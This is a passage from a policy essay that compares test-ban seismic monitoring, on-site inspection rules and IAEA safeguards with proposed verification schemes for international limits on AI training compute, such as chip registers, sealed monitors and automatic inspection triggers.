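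Daley places large AI clusters between those two cases. The clusters are big and fixed in place, but a single one may serve paying customers, researchers and intelligence agencies. A monitor checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can bring chips into use, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading company organises its work.

Another warning is that better analysis helps spies as well as inspectors. Even brief reports that a company is following the rules could, over time, reveal how often it runs experiments. A rival could combine them with satellite images, job advertisements, scientific papers and records of power use. The rival could also store the reports and study them years later with better AI, so a company cannot know how much its reports will eventually reveal.

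Daley's remaining warning, drawn from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, is that scientists can estimate how often a system will miss a violation, but politicians have to decide how much risk to accept. Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban, while the United States wanted seven, and no measurement could show which number was right. The talks failed, and the two governments settled for a partial ban later that year.

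Opponents of an agreement can also use a real technical doubt to keep raising their demands. A state can weaken the seismic signal of a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Critics of a test ban emphasised the conditions in which this would work best, while supporters pointed out how difficult it would be and what the state would risk if caught. Daley expects similar disputes about the smallest hidden training run that monitors must be able to find, how quickly they must find it, and how to count a run divided among several sites.

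He argues that these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying limits the data it shares, so its rival is less certain that the government is complying. The rival's politicians and security agencies then demand stronger proof, which requires more access and makes the first government fear spying even more. Better AI speeds this up because it can extract more secrets from the same data. More efficient training methods also create new doubts about the compute threshold.

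The history of the test ban supports part of this argument. The United States insisted on and won the right to use its own intelligence, so that its agencies could call the treaty verifiable. The Senate still refused consent in 1999, partly because of doubts about verification. But senators also worried about keeping American warheads reliable without tests, so better verification alone might not have changed the vote.

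The monitoring network is a partial exception to Daley's pattern. New stations made it more sensitive without giving foreign inspectors access to weapons laboratories. The cycle he describes depends on how much secret information each improvement in detection exposes, and improvements in seismic monitoring expose little.

### What seismic data give away

Seismic data are easy to share partly because they contain few secrets. They show when, where and how strongly the ground shook. That is close to what the treaty's members are entitled to know about a nuclear test, and it reveals little of value to a rival if the cause was an earthquake or a quarry blast.

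Sharing also costs the suspected state little, because other countries can record the same waves on their own land without help from Vienna.

Other parts of the network can reveal military secrets. In August 2019 an explosion during a weapons test near Nyonoksa in northern Russia briefly raised radiation levels. Within days, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data to Vienna, and a Russian deputy foreign minister said that Russia supplied such data voluntarily. Whatever caused the interruption, traces of radioactivity might have helped outsiders work out what had exploded. A host that controls a station can cut off its data when they become sensitive.

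The treaty also has rules to protect confidential information, and states receive data through secure accounts for authorised users. Equal access means access for all members, not for the public. The general argument still holds for seismic data, but it is weaker for other signals, and very little of it applies to records from inside a data centre.

### Revealing only whether a run complies

Daley proposes a requirement he calls "filterability". Monitors should be able to separate the fact they need, such as whether a training run stayed below the threshold, from everything else the data might reveal. A promise to ignore the rest would not be enough. The inspected country should also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley wants experts to test how much a system leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its answers with other data.

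Soft covers hid the shape of warheads from New START inspectors. Similarly, an AI monitor might use a sealed device that takes detailed readings inside a data centre and sends out only a short answer.

The device's reports need to be designed so that they don't reveal a company's training schedule. Suppose the device reports every hour whether a cluster is training a model. Over a hundred days, it would send 2,400 yes-or-no answers, which would show when the run started, how often it broke down and how long repairs took. If the device instead reported once a week whether the cluster had stayed within the limit, the answer would be the same every week for a company that complied, and its schedule would stay secret. Monitors would wait up to a week for a warning, which is tolerable for a run that takes months but could be too slow for a short one.

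Power readings also need filtering, even though they contain no code or data. The building meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated detects training from the regular rhythm of its power use, which also shows how long each training step takes. A rival might use this to estimate how efficiently the company trains. If the meter analysed the readings itself and then deleted them, it would reveal less, but inspectors would have to trust its result, and the company would have to trust that it was not secretly sending more.

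Cryptography could reduce the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof is a calculation that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a company could prove that its recorded training compute was below the limit while keeping the model, the data and the exact amount secret. Daley cites recent work on "minimal disclosure" that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks. He considers it useful, but thinks it is still a conjecture that a complete monitoring system could keep its secrets from a hostile government.

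Zero-knowledge proofs might also restore some of the equality of the test ban system. With some kinds, anyone who has the proof can check it, so an AI secretariat could send it to every member. A small country's specialists could then confirm the result without seeing any training code, and checking a declared run would no longer be limited to the two governments that receive the detailed information under the MIRI draft.

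A proof can only cover the records that go into it, however. If a company trains a model on chips that nobody has registered, its proof about the registered chips can still be valid. To judge whether a country was complying, other governments would also need to know whether its list of chips was complete, which they could not learn from the proof.

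## On-site inspection triggered by data

A seismic record cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear, so inspectors may have to visit the site. Under the test ban treaty, they could search the ground for traces that distant sensors miss, but only after a government had requested the inspection and 30 members of the Executive Council had voted for it. Inspections may also be needed for AI chips, because a list of registered chips cannot prove that no others exist. One AI proposal would let an anomaly in the data trigger an inspection without a request or a vote.

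### From request to arrival

Any party to the treaty may request an inspection on another party's territory or in a place that belongs to no state, such as the open ocean. The secretariat in Vienna cannot request one, even if its data look suspicious. According to CTBTO's published treaty text, the request must rest on technical evidence from the monitoring network or from a state's own sensors, so a defector's testimony alone would presumably not be enough.

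An inspection request must give the place, depth and time of the event, with margins of error, the boundaries of the area to search, and all the data on which the request is based. The Director-General sends it to every party within 24 hours, so a government that relies on a secret sensor has to reveal something about what the sensor can do. Chalmers and Wingo point out that some governments may refuse to share such evidence, and that others may not trust it or know how to interpret it.

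The treaty sets a deadline for each step. Counted from the request, the latest dates are:

| Latest day | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | All parties receive the request |
| 4 | The Executive Council votes |
| 6 | The team arrives in the country |
| 9 | The team starts work in the inspection area |
| 29 | The team sends the Council a progress report |
| 32 | The Council decides whether to stop the inspection |
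| 64 | The inspection ends, unless the Council extends it |
| 134 | The inspection ends after the longest possible extension |

The early deadlines are short because some of the evidence fades. Half of any xenon-133, one of the radioactive gases that may seep out of the ground, decays about every five days, and aftershocks around the explosion die away. Chalmers and Wingo write that this divided the negotiators. Israel, India and Pakistan were among the states that wanted compulsory consultation before the Council considered any request, while others feared the evidence would disappear during the talks. Under the final text, a government that skips consultation has to explain why.

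### Searching the ground

The inspection area must be a single block of at most 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across. The team may have up to 40 people in the country, or more during drilling. None may be a citizen of the requesting or the inspected state. With 40 inspectors and the largest permitted area, each would have 25 square kilometres to cover, so the team first has to narrow the search.

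Inspectors begin by flying over the area with binoculars and cameras. They need the host's consent to use infrared or radiation sensors in flight. On the ground, they may at first take photographs, measure radiation, collect samples of soil, water and gas, and set out seismometers to detect aftershocks. If the Council lets the inspection continue after the progress report, they may also look for a hidden cavity using radar, magnetic and gravity measurements, and seismic signals they generate themselves. Drilling for radioactive rock requires separate approval by a majority of the Council.

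Throughout the search, the host can use managed access, which lets it cover sensitive equipment and limit radiation detectors to showing whether relevant substances are present. It may also close off up to 50 square kilometres, in patches of no more than four square kilometres each. Inspectors can work up to the edge of a closed patch and look across it. They must stay out of most buildings until the Council has approved the inspection's continuation, and even then they must show why they need to go in. The host has the final say on access, but it must try to answer the inspectors' questions by other means and may not use these rules to hide a violation.

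An underground explosion can leave traces over a wide area, so inspectors can be kept out of 5% of a full-sized search area and still find some. The same rules would ruin the inspection of a data centre, because most data centres would fit inside a single area closed to inspectors, and all the useful evidence is in buildings they might not enter for a month.

The team's final report also records how much access it had. The Council considers whether the requesting state abused its rights. If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or stops an inspection for that reason, it can make the requesting state pay for the secretariat's preparations. It can also suspend that state's right to request inspections or to serve on the Council.

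### Rehearsals in Kazakhstan, Jordan and Namibia

Real inspections can't take place until the treaty is in force, so the secretariat has tested its methods in exercises. It held the first large exercise in Kazakhstan in 2008 and the second in Jordan in 2014. The Jordanian exercise brought more than 200 people to an area near the Dead Sea for five weeks, according to EARTH Magazine's *On-site inspections*.

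The exercise in Jordan used a fictional but technically realistic scenario, with no real nuclear explosion for the team to find. The Jordan Times reported that Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, called it a success and said it proved that the team could detect any kind of nuclear explosion, which is more than such an exercise can prove. Chalmers and Wingo, drawing on work by the US National Academy of Sciences, write that an inspection would very probably find evidence of an explosion larger than about 100 tons. The seismic network has a similar limit, so inspectors would be most useful for confirming that an explosion the network had already detected was nuclear, and less reliable for a very small test like the one the United States alleges at Lop Nur.

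The secretariat planned to hold a third exercise in Sri Lanka in 2025 (CTBTO, *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*), but later moved it to Namibia and scheduled it for 10 October to 20 November 2026. The exercise involved about 250 experts, including outside evaluators, and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Teams searched about 900 square kilometres for sites that the organisers had planted. The exercise cost 150 million Namibian dollars, or roughly US$9 million, according to Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026).

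According to Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper*, a paper comparing the exercises in Kazakhstan and Jordan recommended stronger logistics and better ways of combining data for the one in Namibia. Logistics are hard to test realistically. Some of the equipment for Namibia travelled by sea, which can take weeks, while a real team would have six days from the request to reach the country. According to a conference poster published by CTBTO (2025), some artificiality is unavoidable because the organisers of an exercise can choose the location in advance. The host government has also invited them, so it is hard to learn from an exercise how inspectors would cope with a host determined to obstruct them.

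### Voting to start an inspection or to stop one

Approving an inspection takes 30 of the Council's 51 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The requesting state and the suspected state may join the debate but may not vote. If both have seats on the Council, 30 of the other 49 members must vote yes, and 20 governments can block the inspection by abstaining.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the opposite rule. Under its challenge inspection procedure, one state can demand an inspection of another at short notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope.

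The difference matters most when the suspect is powerful. Suppose a major power and its accuser both sit on the test ban's Council. Of the other 49 members, 23 want an inspection, 12 are allies of the suspect and vote against, and 14 depend on its trade or loans and abstain. The request fails because it needs 30 votes in favor. Under the chemical convention's rule, the suspect would need 39 votes to stop the inspection and would have only 12. A powerful government can often persuade weaker ones to stay out of a dispute, but getting most of the Council to vote publicly to protect it would be much harder.

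The test ban treaty itself switches to the opposite rule after the progress report, when the inspection continues unless a majority of all Council members, at least 26, vote to stop it. Starting an inspection is therefore the hardest political step. The National Academy of Sciences concedes, in a passage that Chalmers and Wingo quote, that the Council may demand such strong evidence that it never approves an inspection.

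### The reluctance to accuse

An easier voting rule does not help if no government asks for an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, but by 2024 no state had requested a challenge inspection.

States have usually preferred to raise their suspicions privately. According to Chalmers and Wingo, the United Kingdom told a review conference in 2003 that it had resolved several concerns about other countries' declarations through confidential talks, without invoking the convention's formal procedures. After a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in England in 2018, Britain again went through diplomatic channels. Britain and other states then imposed sanctions and expelled Russian diplomats.

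Two years later, a nerve agent of the same family poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. This time 45 states used the convention's formal procedure for asking questions. They asked Russia what it was doing about the case, but didn't directly ask whether it was responsible. Russia called their suspicions "far-fetched".

Inspections would have been hard to use in these cases, because an inspector needs a place to inspect and a poisoning does not reveal where someone made the poison. Demanding an inspection is also risky for a government, because if the team finds nothing, the suspect can present the result as proof of innocence.

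In the Uppsala proposal, Andersson Sundén and colleagues give another explanation, which is that formal challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a great power as its patron. Syria, an ally of Russia, fits this account. After the chemical weapons inspectorate found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria had used chemical weapons in 2017, member states demanded full declarations and later suspended some of Syria's rights, but none requested a challenge inspection. However, patronage cannot be the whole explanation, because nobody has used the procedure against states without a patron either.

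### Inspecting data centres

Wasil and colleagues cite the test ban's inspections only for chip factories. For data centres they draw mainly on other agreements, such as New START, which allowed each side 18 inspections a year. New START inspectors checked particular items at known bases rather than searching a region for traces of an event.

At a data centre, inspectors would compare the chips' identification numbers with the declared list and check that the site's total computing power was within the limit. They would also look for signs of tampering and examine records of large training runs. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an agreement could add permanent on-site inspectors or short-notice challenge inspections.

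By counting chips, inspectors can tell that a data centre is too large, but not what it has been used for. Wasil and colleagues think that inspectors will probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect forbidden training, and warn that an operator could hide hardware or alter the logs. An inspection agreement signed before such chips were common would therefore enforce limits on hardware much better than limits on training.

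The MIRI draft also provides for challenge inspections, modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. These inspections suit the draft's low limit on training compute, because outside sensors would probably miss a run just over it. Suspicion would be more likely to come from an intelligence service or an employee. Wasil and colleagues include whistleblowers among their ten methods of detection. The test ban's rules on evidence would be too narrow to allow an insider's tip.

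The voting rule would be especially important under the MIRI draft, whose Executive Council would start with only the United States and China. On a council of two, requiring a majority in favour would let either country block an inspection of itself. Under the chemical convention's rule, neither could do so alone. But either country would be powerful enough to turn the inspectors away anyway, and the other would then have to decide whether to abandon the agreement over it.

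### An automatic trigger

With the automatic trigger that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose, no one would have to make an accusation to start an inspection. The test ban treaty has no such trigger, and one would be difficult to run because about a dozen events a day still look like possible explosions after screening. If each led to an inspection, the CTBTO would have to send out more than 4,000 teams a year, nearly all of them to the sites of earthquakes or to quarries.

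Governments' own specialists now filter out nearly all of these events. An automatic system for AI would need a formula to do this filtering, and the parties would have to agree on it in advance. They would probably fight over the formula as hard as over a vote. A country with many large data centres would want a high threshold for alarms, while its rivals would want a low one.

The advantage is that countries would argue over the formula before anyone knew who would be inspected under it. A small country might never dare to accuse a major power, but it could support a general rule that later applied to one.

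The test ban's penalties for abuse would not work for automatic alarms, because they punish the state that makes a bad request, and no state requests an inspection triggered by an alarm. An operator could set off false alarms on purpose, for example by running permitted work in a pattern that resembles training. After several wasted visits, other governments might stop taking the alarms seriously. The agreement would need its own remedy, such as letting the inspectorate raise the alarm threshold for a site where it had repeatedly found no violation, although a patient violator could exploit that too.

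A suspected government could also withhold the data that an automatic trigger relies on. The agreement could treat missing data as an anomaly, so that switching off a meter would lead to an inspection. Some gaps would be innocent, however, because equipment fails.

As a compromise, an alarm could start an inspection unless the council voted within a few days to stop it. Nobody would have to make an accusation, but governments could still prevent an obviously pointless visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar voting rule for challenge inspections, and the test ban treaty has one for inspections that are under way.

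### How many alarms would be real

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose that inspectors monitor 1,000 data centres, five of which are breaking the rules. The detector catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of innocent sites. On average it flags 4.5 of the five violators and 19.9 of the 995 innocent sites, or about 24 sites in all. The share of alarms that are real is

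(5 × 0.90) ÷ (5 × 0.90 + 995 × 0.02) = 4.5 ÷ 24.4 ≈ 18%.

Fewer than one alarm in five would lead inspectors to a real violation, and the share would fall further if the agreement worked well. If fear of inspection reduced the number of violators from five to one, only about 4% of the alarms would be real. Critics could then cite the many fruitless visits as evidence that the system was useless, when in fact the visits found nothing because hardly anyone was cheating.

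The number of false alarms also depends on the period the error rate covers. Inspectors would face about 20 a year if the 2% applied to a whole year of monitoring, but nearly 240 if it applied to each month. Anyone who proposes an automatic trigger therefore has to say how often the system makes its decision, as well as how accurate it is.

A second source of data can help a great deal, depending on how inspectors use it. Suppose that the second source has the same error rates as the first:

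| When inspectors go | Violators flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source raises an alarm | 4.5 | 19.9 | 18% |
| Both of two independent sources do | 4.05 | 0.4 | 91% |
| Both do, but half of the false alarms coincide | 4.05 | 9.95 | 29% |
| Either of two independent sources does | 4.95 | 39.4 | 11% |

If inspectors visit a site only when both sources flag it, and the sources' errors are independent, nearly all false alarms disappear, but inspectors miss about one violator in five instead of one in ten. If half of the innocent sites flagged by the first source are also flagged by the second, requiring both flags removes only half of the first source's false alarms.

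Detectors that respond to the same activity would often be wrong at the same time. For example, a power meter and a chip's own sensors may both register a large batch of lawful work as training. Export records are more likely to be wrong in different cases, since an unexplained delivery of chips has nothing to do with the pattern of a building's power use. A less accurate source of a different kind could therefore be more useful than another good detector of the same kind.

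Wasil and colleagues recommend combining methods so that the strengths of some cover the weaknesses of others. This improves the chance of catching a violator, especially one who has learned to fool one sensor. But if every method can trigger an inspection by itself, each new method also adds false alarms, as the last line of the table shows.

Inspectors could get most of both benefits by working in stages. After an alarm from any source, they would look more closely at the other data and ask the operator about it, then visit only if the case remained suspicious. The test ban treaty encourages the same order. Asking a question costs much less than a visit and exposes fewer of a company's secrets. But it also warns a guilty operator, so the agreement would need a way to preserve evidence while the operator prepared an answer.

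The number of inspections also matters because the test ban treaty doesn't require any state to accept two inspections at the same time. If all 24 alarms came from one country and each inspection lasted the full 60 days, the last would end almost four years after the first began. Inspecting a building should take far less time than searching a desert, but an AI agreement would still need to allow several inspections at once in a country with hundreds of data centres.

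### What remains after a training run

A nuclear explosion permanently changes the rock around it. The gas may fade within weeks or months, but radioactive debris stays underground, where a drill can reach it years later. A training run leaves no comparable mark on a data centre. The chips look the same afterwards, and an operator can switch them to serving customers within hours.

Some evidence would probably survive in files. During a long run, developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model so that they can restart after a failure, and they record how well the training is going. Inspectors with these files could establish quite precisely what had happened, but an operator could delete or move them long before the inspectors arrived. Under the test ban's timetable, the operator would have up to nine days between the request and the start of the inspection.

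Other records are harder to remove because electricity companies, chip suppliers and customers hold copies. Inspectors could use these records to check the operator's account of how it used the chips. Suppose they find 32,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and the operator can account for only 40 of the past 90 days. The other 50 days would have been enough for about 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That would be a serious discrepancy if the limit were 10^25 FLOP, but the chips might have been idle or broken. Power records could show whether they had been running.

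Wasil and colleagues propose interviews with key personnel at AI companies as another source of evidence. Hiding a large training run from interviewers would require many people to tell the same false story. Interviews work best when employees can speak privately and have legal protection afterwards, which some governments would not provide.

The most reliable evidence would come from equipment that inspectors had installed before the run. A sealed device with its own memory could keep a record of the chips' activity that the operator could not erase without detection. A broken seal would itself justify further questions. Because the device has to be in place before anyone suspects the site, it works only in data centres that the operator has already declared.

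At an undeclared site, inspectors might find a room full of chips and no usable records. The chips alone could be a violation under an agreement that required owners to register them. A model trained there would be much harder to find. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on a drive small enough to carry out in a pocket.

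## What AI proposals take from IAEA safeguards instead

Stored plutonium, like a rack of AI chips, emits no signal that a station abroad could record. The IAEA therefore has governments declare the nuclear material they hold, and its inspectors check whether any is missing. AI proposals to control chips mostly follow this approach, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed example.

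### Keeping accounts of nuclear material

Almost every state without nuclear weapons has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement covers all the nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, including any that the government has failed to declare. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, inspectors in such a state try to detect the removal of declared material from a declared site, the secret production or processing of material at such a site, and undeclared material elsewhere in the country. The equivalents for AI would be moving registered chips to a hidden site, using a registered data centre for a forbidden training run, and building an undeclared data centre.

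Full accounting starts once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. For material that stays in the country's nuclear industry, it ends only when the material is used up or nobody could practicably recover it. In between, the operator of each plant records what arrives and what leaves, and periodically measures what is there. Inspectors then check the balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

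Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 120 kg. It should have 380 kg left. If the operator finds only 378 kg, the other 2 kg may be stuck in the pipes, the measurements may be wrong, or someone may have secretly diverted the material.

The agency judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes the official definition, which allows for losses during manufacture. The figure therefore differs from a critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction. A timeliness goal sets how soon after a diversion inspectors should be able to detect it.

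| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The time limits follow from how long a state would need to turn the material into part of a bomb. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency assumes that the state has already built secret workshops, practised on substitute materials and tested the rest of the weapon. Even so, the time limits are not always strict enough. The agency estimates that such a state could convert plutonium metal in seven to ten days, so an alarm after a month could come too late.

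Accounting also works less well at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Chips are much easier to account for because they can be counted individually and can carry serial numbers. Inspectors who find 31,990 chips where the register lists 32,000 know that ten are missing.

### Seals, cameras and wider access

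IAEA inspectors can't be everywhere, so they leave equipment behind. NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* gives the examples of video cameras in spent fuel stores and seals on reactor components. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it can't stop them. If it is intact at the next visit, inspectors can rely on their last measurement instead of repeating it. The agency has about 23,000 seals, 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors in place worldwide. Inspectors also check each plant against the plans its government submitted, since an unexplained pipe or room could be used to remove material unseen.

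These checks show whether a declaration is correct, but not whether it is complete. The Additional Protocol helps establish completeness, because a state that accepts it also reports on activities such as uranium mining and lets inspectors visit more places.

The results for 2024 show how much harder completeness is to establish. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other field activities that year, at over 1,300 sites. Its access was widest in the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. It concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything else. This does not mean that it suspected those states, only that it had not yet ruled out secret activity there.

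The United States and China are under much weaker rules because they, like the other three recognised nuclear-weapon states, have only "voluntary offer" agreements. Under these agreements, a government lists facilities that the IAEA may inspect, and the agency picks some of them. The government can later withdraw material from safeguards. So the IAEA has never applied comprehensive safeguards to the two countries that matter most for an AI agreement.

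### A register of chips

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each government would register every chip cluster above a set size within 120 days. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The new agency would have to approve each move. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, much as uranium stays in the IAEA's accounts until nobody can recover it.

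Tracking would begin at the factories that make the processors and their high-bandwidth memory. This should be easier than tracking equipment for making nuclear material. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that each of the dual-use nuclear goods under export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Belfield thinks a basic chip registry could start with reports from just six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip disappeared, its last recorded holder would be responsible, so every company in the chain would have a reason to check its customers.

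Belfield suggests that auditors check a random sample of chips, because a company preparing a very large training run would have to divert a great many. IAEA inspectors also choose samples at random when there are too many items to check. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing item, they need to check roughly

sample = total × (1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number missing)).

If 320 chips are missing from a register of 32,000, inspectors need to check a random sample of about 300, but if only 16 are missing, they need to check about 5,500. Random audits can therefore catch the large diversions that concern Belfield with relatively few checks, but enforcing limits as low as those in the MIRI draft would take many more.

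### Three streams of information

The IAEA checks a state's accounts against other evidence. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 tools the agency uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme and looks for an AI equivalent of each. The IAEA's tools draw on information the state reports, information the agency collects through inspections and other fieldwork, and information from outside sources, such as news reports or tips from other governments. Analysts compare all three, so a government that lies in its declaration also has to fool the inspectors and keep the truth from outside sources.

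Krawec rates a public database of AI-related news, company announcements, patents and shipping data as highly feasible, because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. The IAEA's own database takes in new items twice a day, and its analysts confirm or discard each one. Krawec gives a medium rating to voluntary reports by AI companies, for example on how much compute they use. He gives a low rating to a "hardware inventory report", in which a company confidentially lists all the chips, servers, memory and cooling systems at a data centre, because it would need an international body with the power to demand it.

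Nuclear accounting depends on compulsory declarations, the tool with the lowest rating. Leaving a data centre out of a report is itself a violation only if the report is compulsory. A public database could help analysts find gaps in a declaration, but only once one has been made.

### Sixteen chips and eight kilograms

The MIRI draft requires approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and bans those above 10^24. It also requires any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the hardware rule would affect hardly any private individuals.

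The limits are meant to work together. A cluster of 16 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. Scher and colleagues assume a faster rate, with chips that use a less precise number format and run at half their peak speed. That cuts the times to about a week and two years. On either assumption, the owner of an unmonitored cluster could finish a run that needs approval within about three weeks, but a banned one would take about two years or more.

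Like the significant quantity, the 16-chip limit sets the amount below which inspectors accept that they will not look closely. But eight kilograms of plutonium is already enough for a bomb, whereas the amount of computation sixteen chips produce depends on how long they run. Chips are therefore more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium, a comparison Belfield also makes. The eight kilograms correspond more closely to the 10^24 FLOP that the chips would eventually perform.

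A cheat could try to stay under the limit by splitting the work among several clusters. Ten clusters of 16 chips, working together at the slower rate, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have a fast enough connection or work on the same task, and it bans research into training methods that would help evade monitoring. Similarly, a state could take one kilogram of plutonium from each of eight plants, which is one reason the IAEA evaluates a state as a whole.

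The limit is less convincing for models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. The draft allows further training of such a model only up to 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen chips could exceed that in six months at the slower rate and in about ten weeks at the faster one, so someone could illegally improve a powerful model without a cluster large enough to require registration.

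The chip limit would also have to fall over time. The amount of plutonium that a bomb needs changes slowly, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds every year. To give the same protection, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and about two after two years. Before long it would cover ordinary home computers, which they do not think governments should monitor. Mainly for this reason, they would also ban research that makes training more efficient. That is far more intrusive than counting chips, and the IAEA has never had to suppress physics research to keep its significant quantities valid.

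### How soon inspectors would have to notice

An appendix to the draft gives deadlines for finding existing clusters, starting with the largest. Next to them it lists the time each size of cluster would need for a run of 10^24 FLOP, at the faster rate:

| Size of cluster in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
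| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the very largest clusters, each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a banned run. The IAEA's timeliness goals are similarly based on how long a state would need to make part of a bomb. However, the main text of the draft gives governments 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, while the appendix allows two years for the smallest. Negotiators would have to choose between these deadlines, and Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

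Even if chips are registered, a banned run could finish between checks. At the faster rate, 130 chips could finish one in the 90 days between two updates of the register. A declared data centre with 100,000 chips could do it in an afternoon without moving any of them. Monthly inspections, which are frequent by nuclear standards, would be too far apart to prevent this.

The draft therefore requires continuous monitoring at declared sites. Inspectors could use tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and check the operator's account of what the chips had done. If they couldn't tell whether the use was legal, the operator would have to switch the chips off. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper on verification methods adds that inspectors could repeat some of the logged work on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. It also suggests slowing the connections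 between chips, because large-scale training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does.

A camera in a nuclear fuel store only has to show that nobody has moved the fuel. AI inspectors could use similar tools to check that chips stay in place, but they would need new ones to find out what the chips are computing, because chips in a data centre look the same whatever they compute.

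### Checking civilians and checking rivals

Panda and McKeon object that writers on AI who borrow from nuclear verification "appear to flow freely" between two different kinds. The IAEA does what they call intra-state verification, checking that a country's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. Arms control relies on inter-state verification, in which governments check that their rivals are keeping to agreed limits on weapons or tests. They put the test ban in this second category, as an example of entirely remote verification, and the very intrusive 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles at the opposite extreme.

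Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state that has given up nuclear weapons lets a neutral agency confirm this, but gets no right to inspect the nuclear powers in return. In arms control, each side keeps some weapons and accepts inspections because it gets to inspect the other.

The MIRI draft borrows from both IAEA safeguards and arms control treaties. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft traces the registration and consolidation of chips to START I, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged data on their weapons. It traces the monitoring of chip factories to both the IAEA and the missile treaty, and the use of cameras and sensors in data centres partly to the IAEA. A central agency would collect the declarations, as the IAEA does, but the United States and China would also assess the evidence for themselves, as rivals do in arms control.

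AI proposals can borrow tools such as cameras from both safeguards and arms control, but countries that accept a tool in one setting may not accept it in another. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's monitoring of more than 700 nuclear facilities as a precedent for on-site monitoring, but most of these facilities are in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. A large American data centre that serves intelligence agencies as well as paying customers has more in common with a missile factory. At the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, American inspectors monitored the perimeter and the gate but could not go inside. Neither safeguards nor arms control offers a good precedent for a rival's inspectors working permanently inside such a data centre.

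Military sites would be especially difficult. A state under comprehensive safeguards can withdraw nuclear material from them for a permitted military use, such as fuelling submarines, after making an arrangement with the IAEA. The MIRI draft keeps sensitive data centres under monitoring but allows more automated methods and less access for foreign inspectors. This might persuade armed forces to accept the agreement, but inspectors would see least in the places where a government could most easily hide a secret project.

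### Objections to an "IAEA for AI"

Belfield answers three objections that critics raised when politicians and AI executives began calling for an "IAEA for AI" in 2023. The critics said that the world did not agree on the danger, that AI is software rather than a physical material, and that the IAEA itself has failed.

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons could do. Belfield concedes that there is no comparable scientific consensus on the dangers of AI, but expects safety tests of new models to supply evidence. They may, but finding a dangerous ability in a laboratory test is unlikely to change as many minds as the destruction of two cities did. Belfield also stresses that the nuclear system grew slowly. The IAEA's model agreement for comprehensive inspections came thirteen years after the agency was founded. AI governance may not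 have that long if the compute needed for a given capability falls as fast as Scher and colleagues expect.

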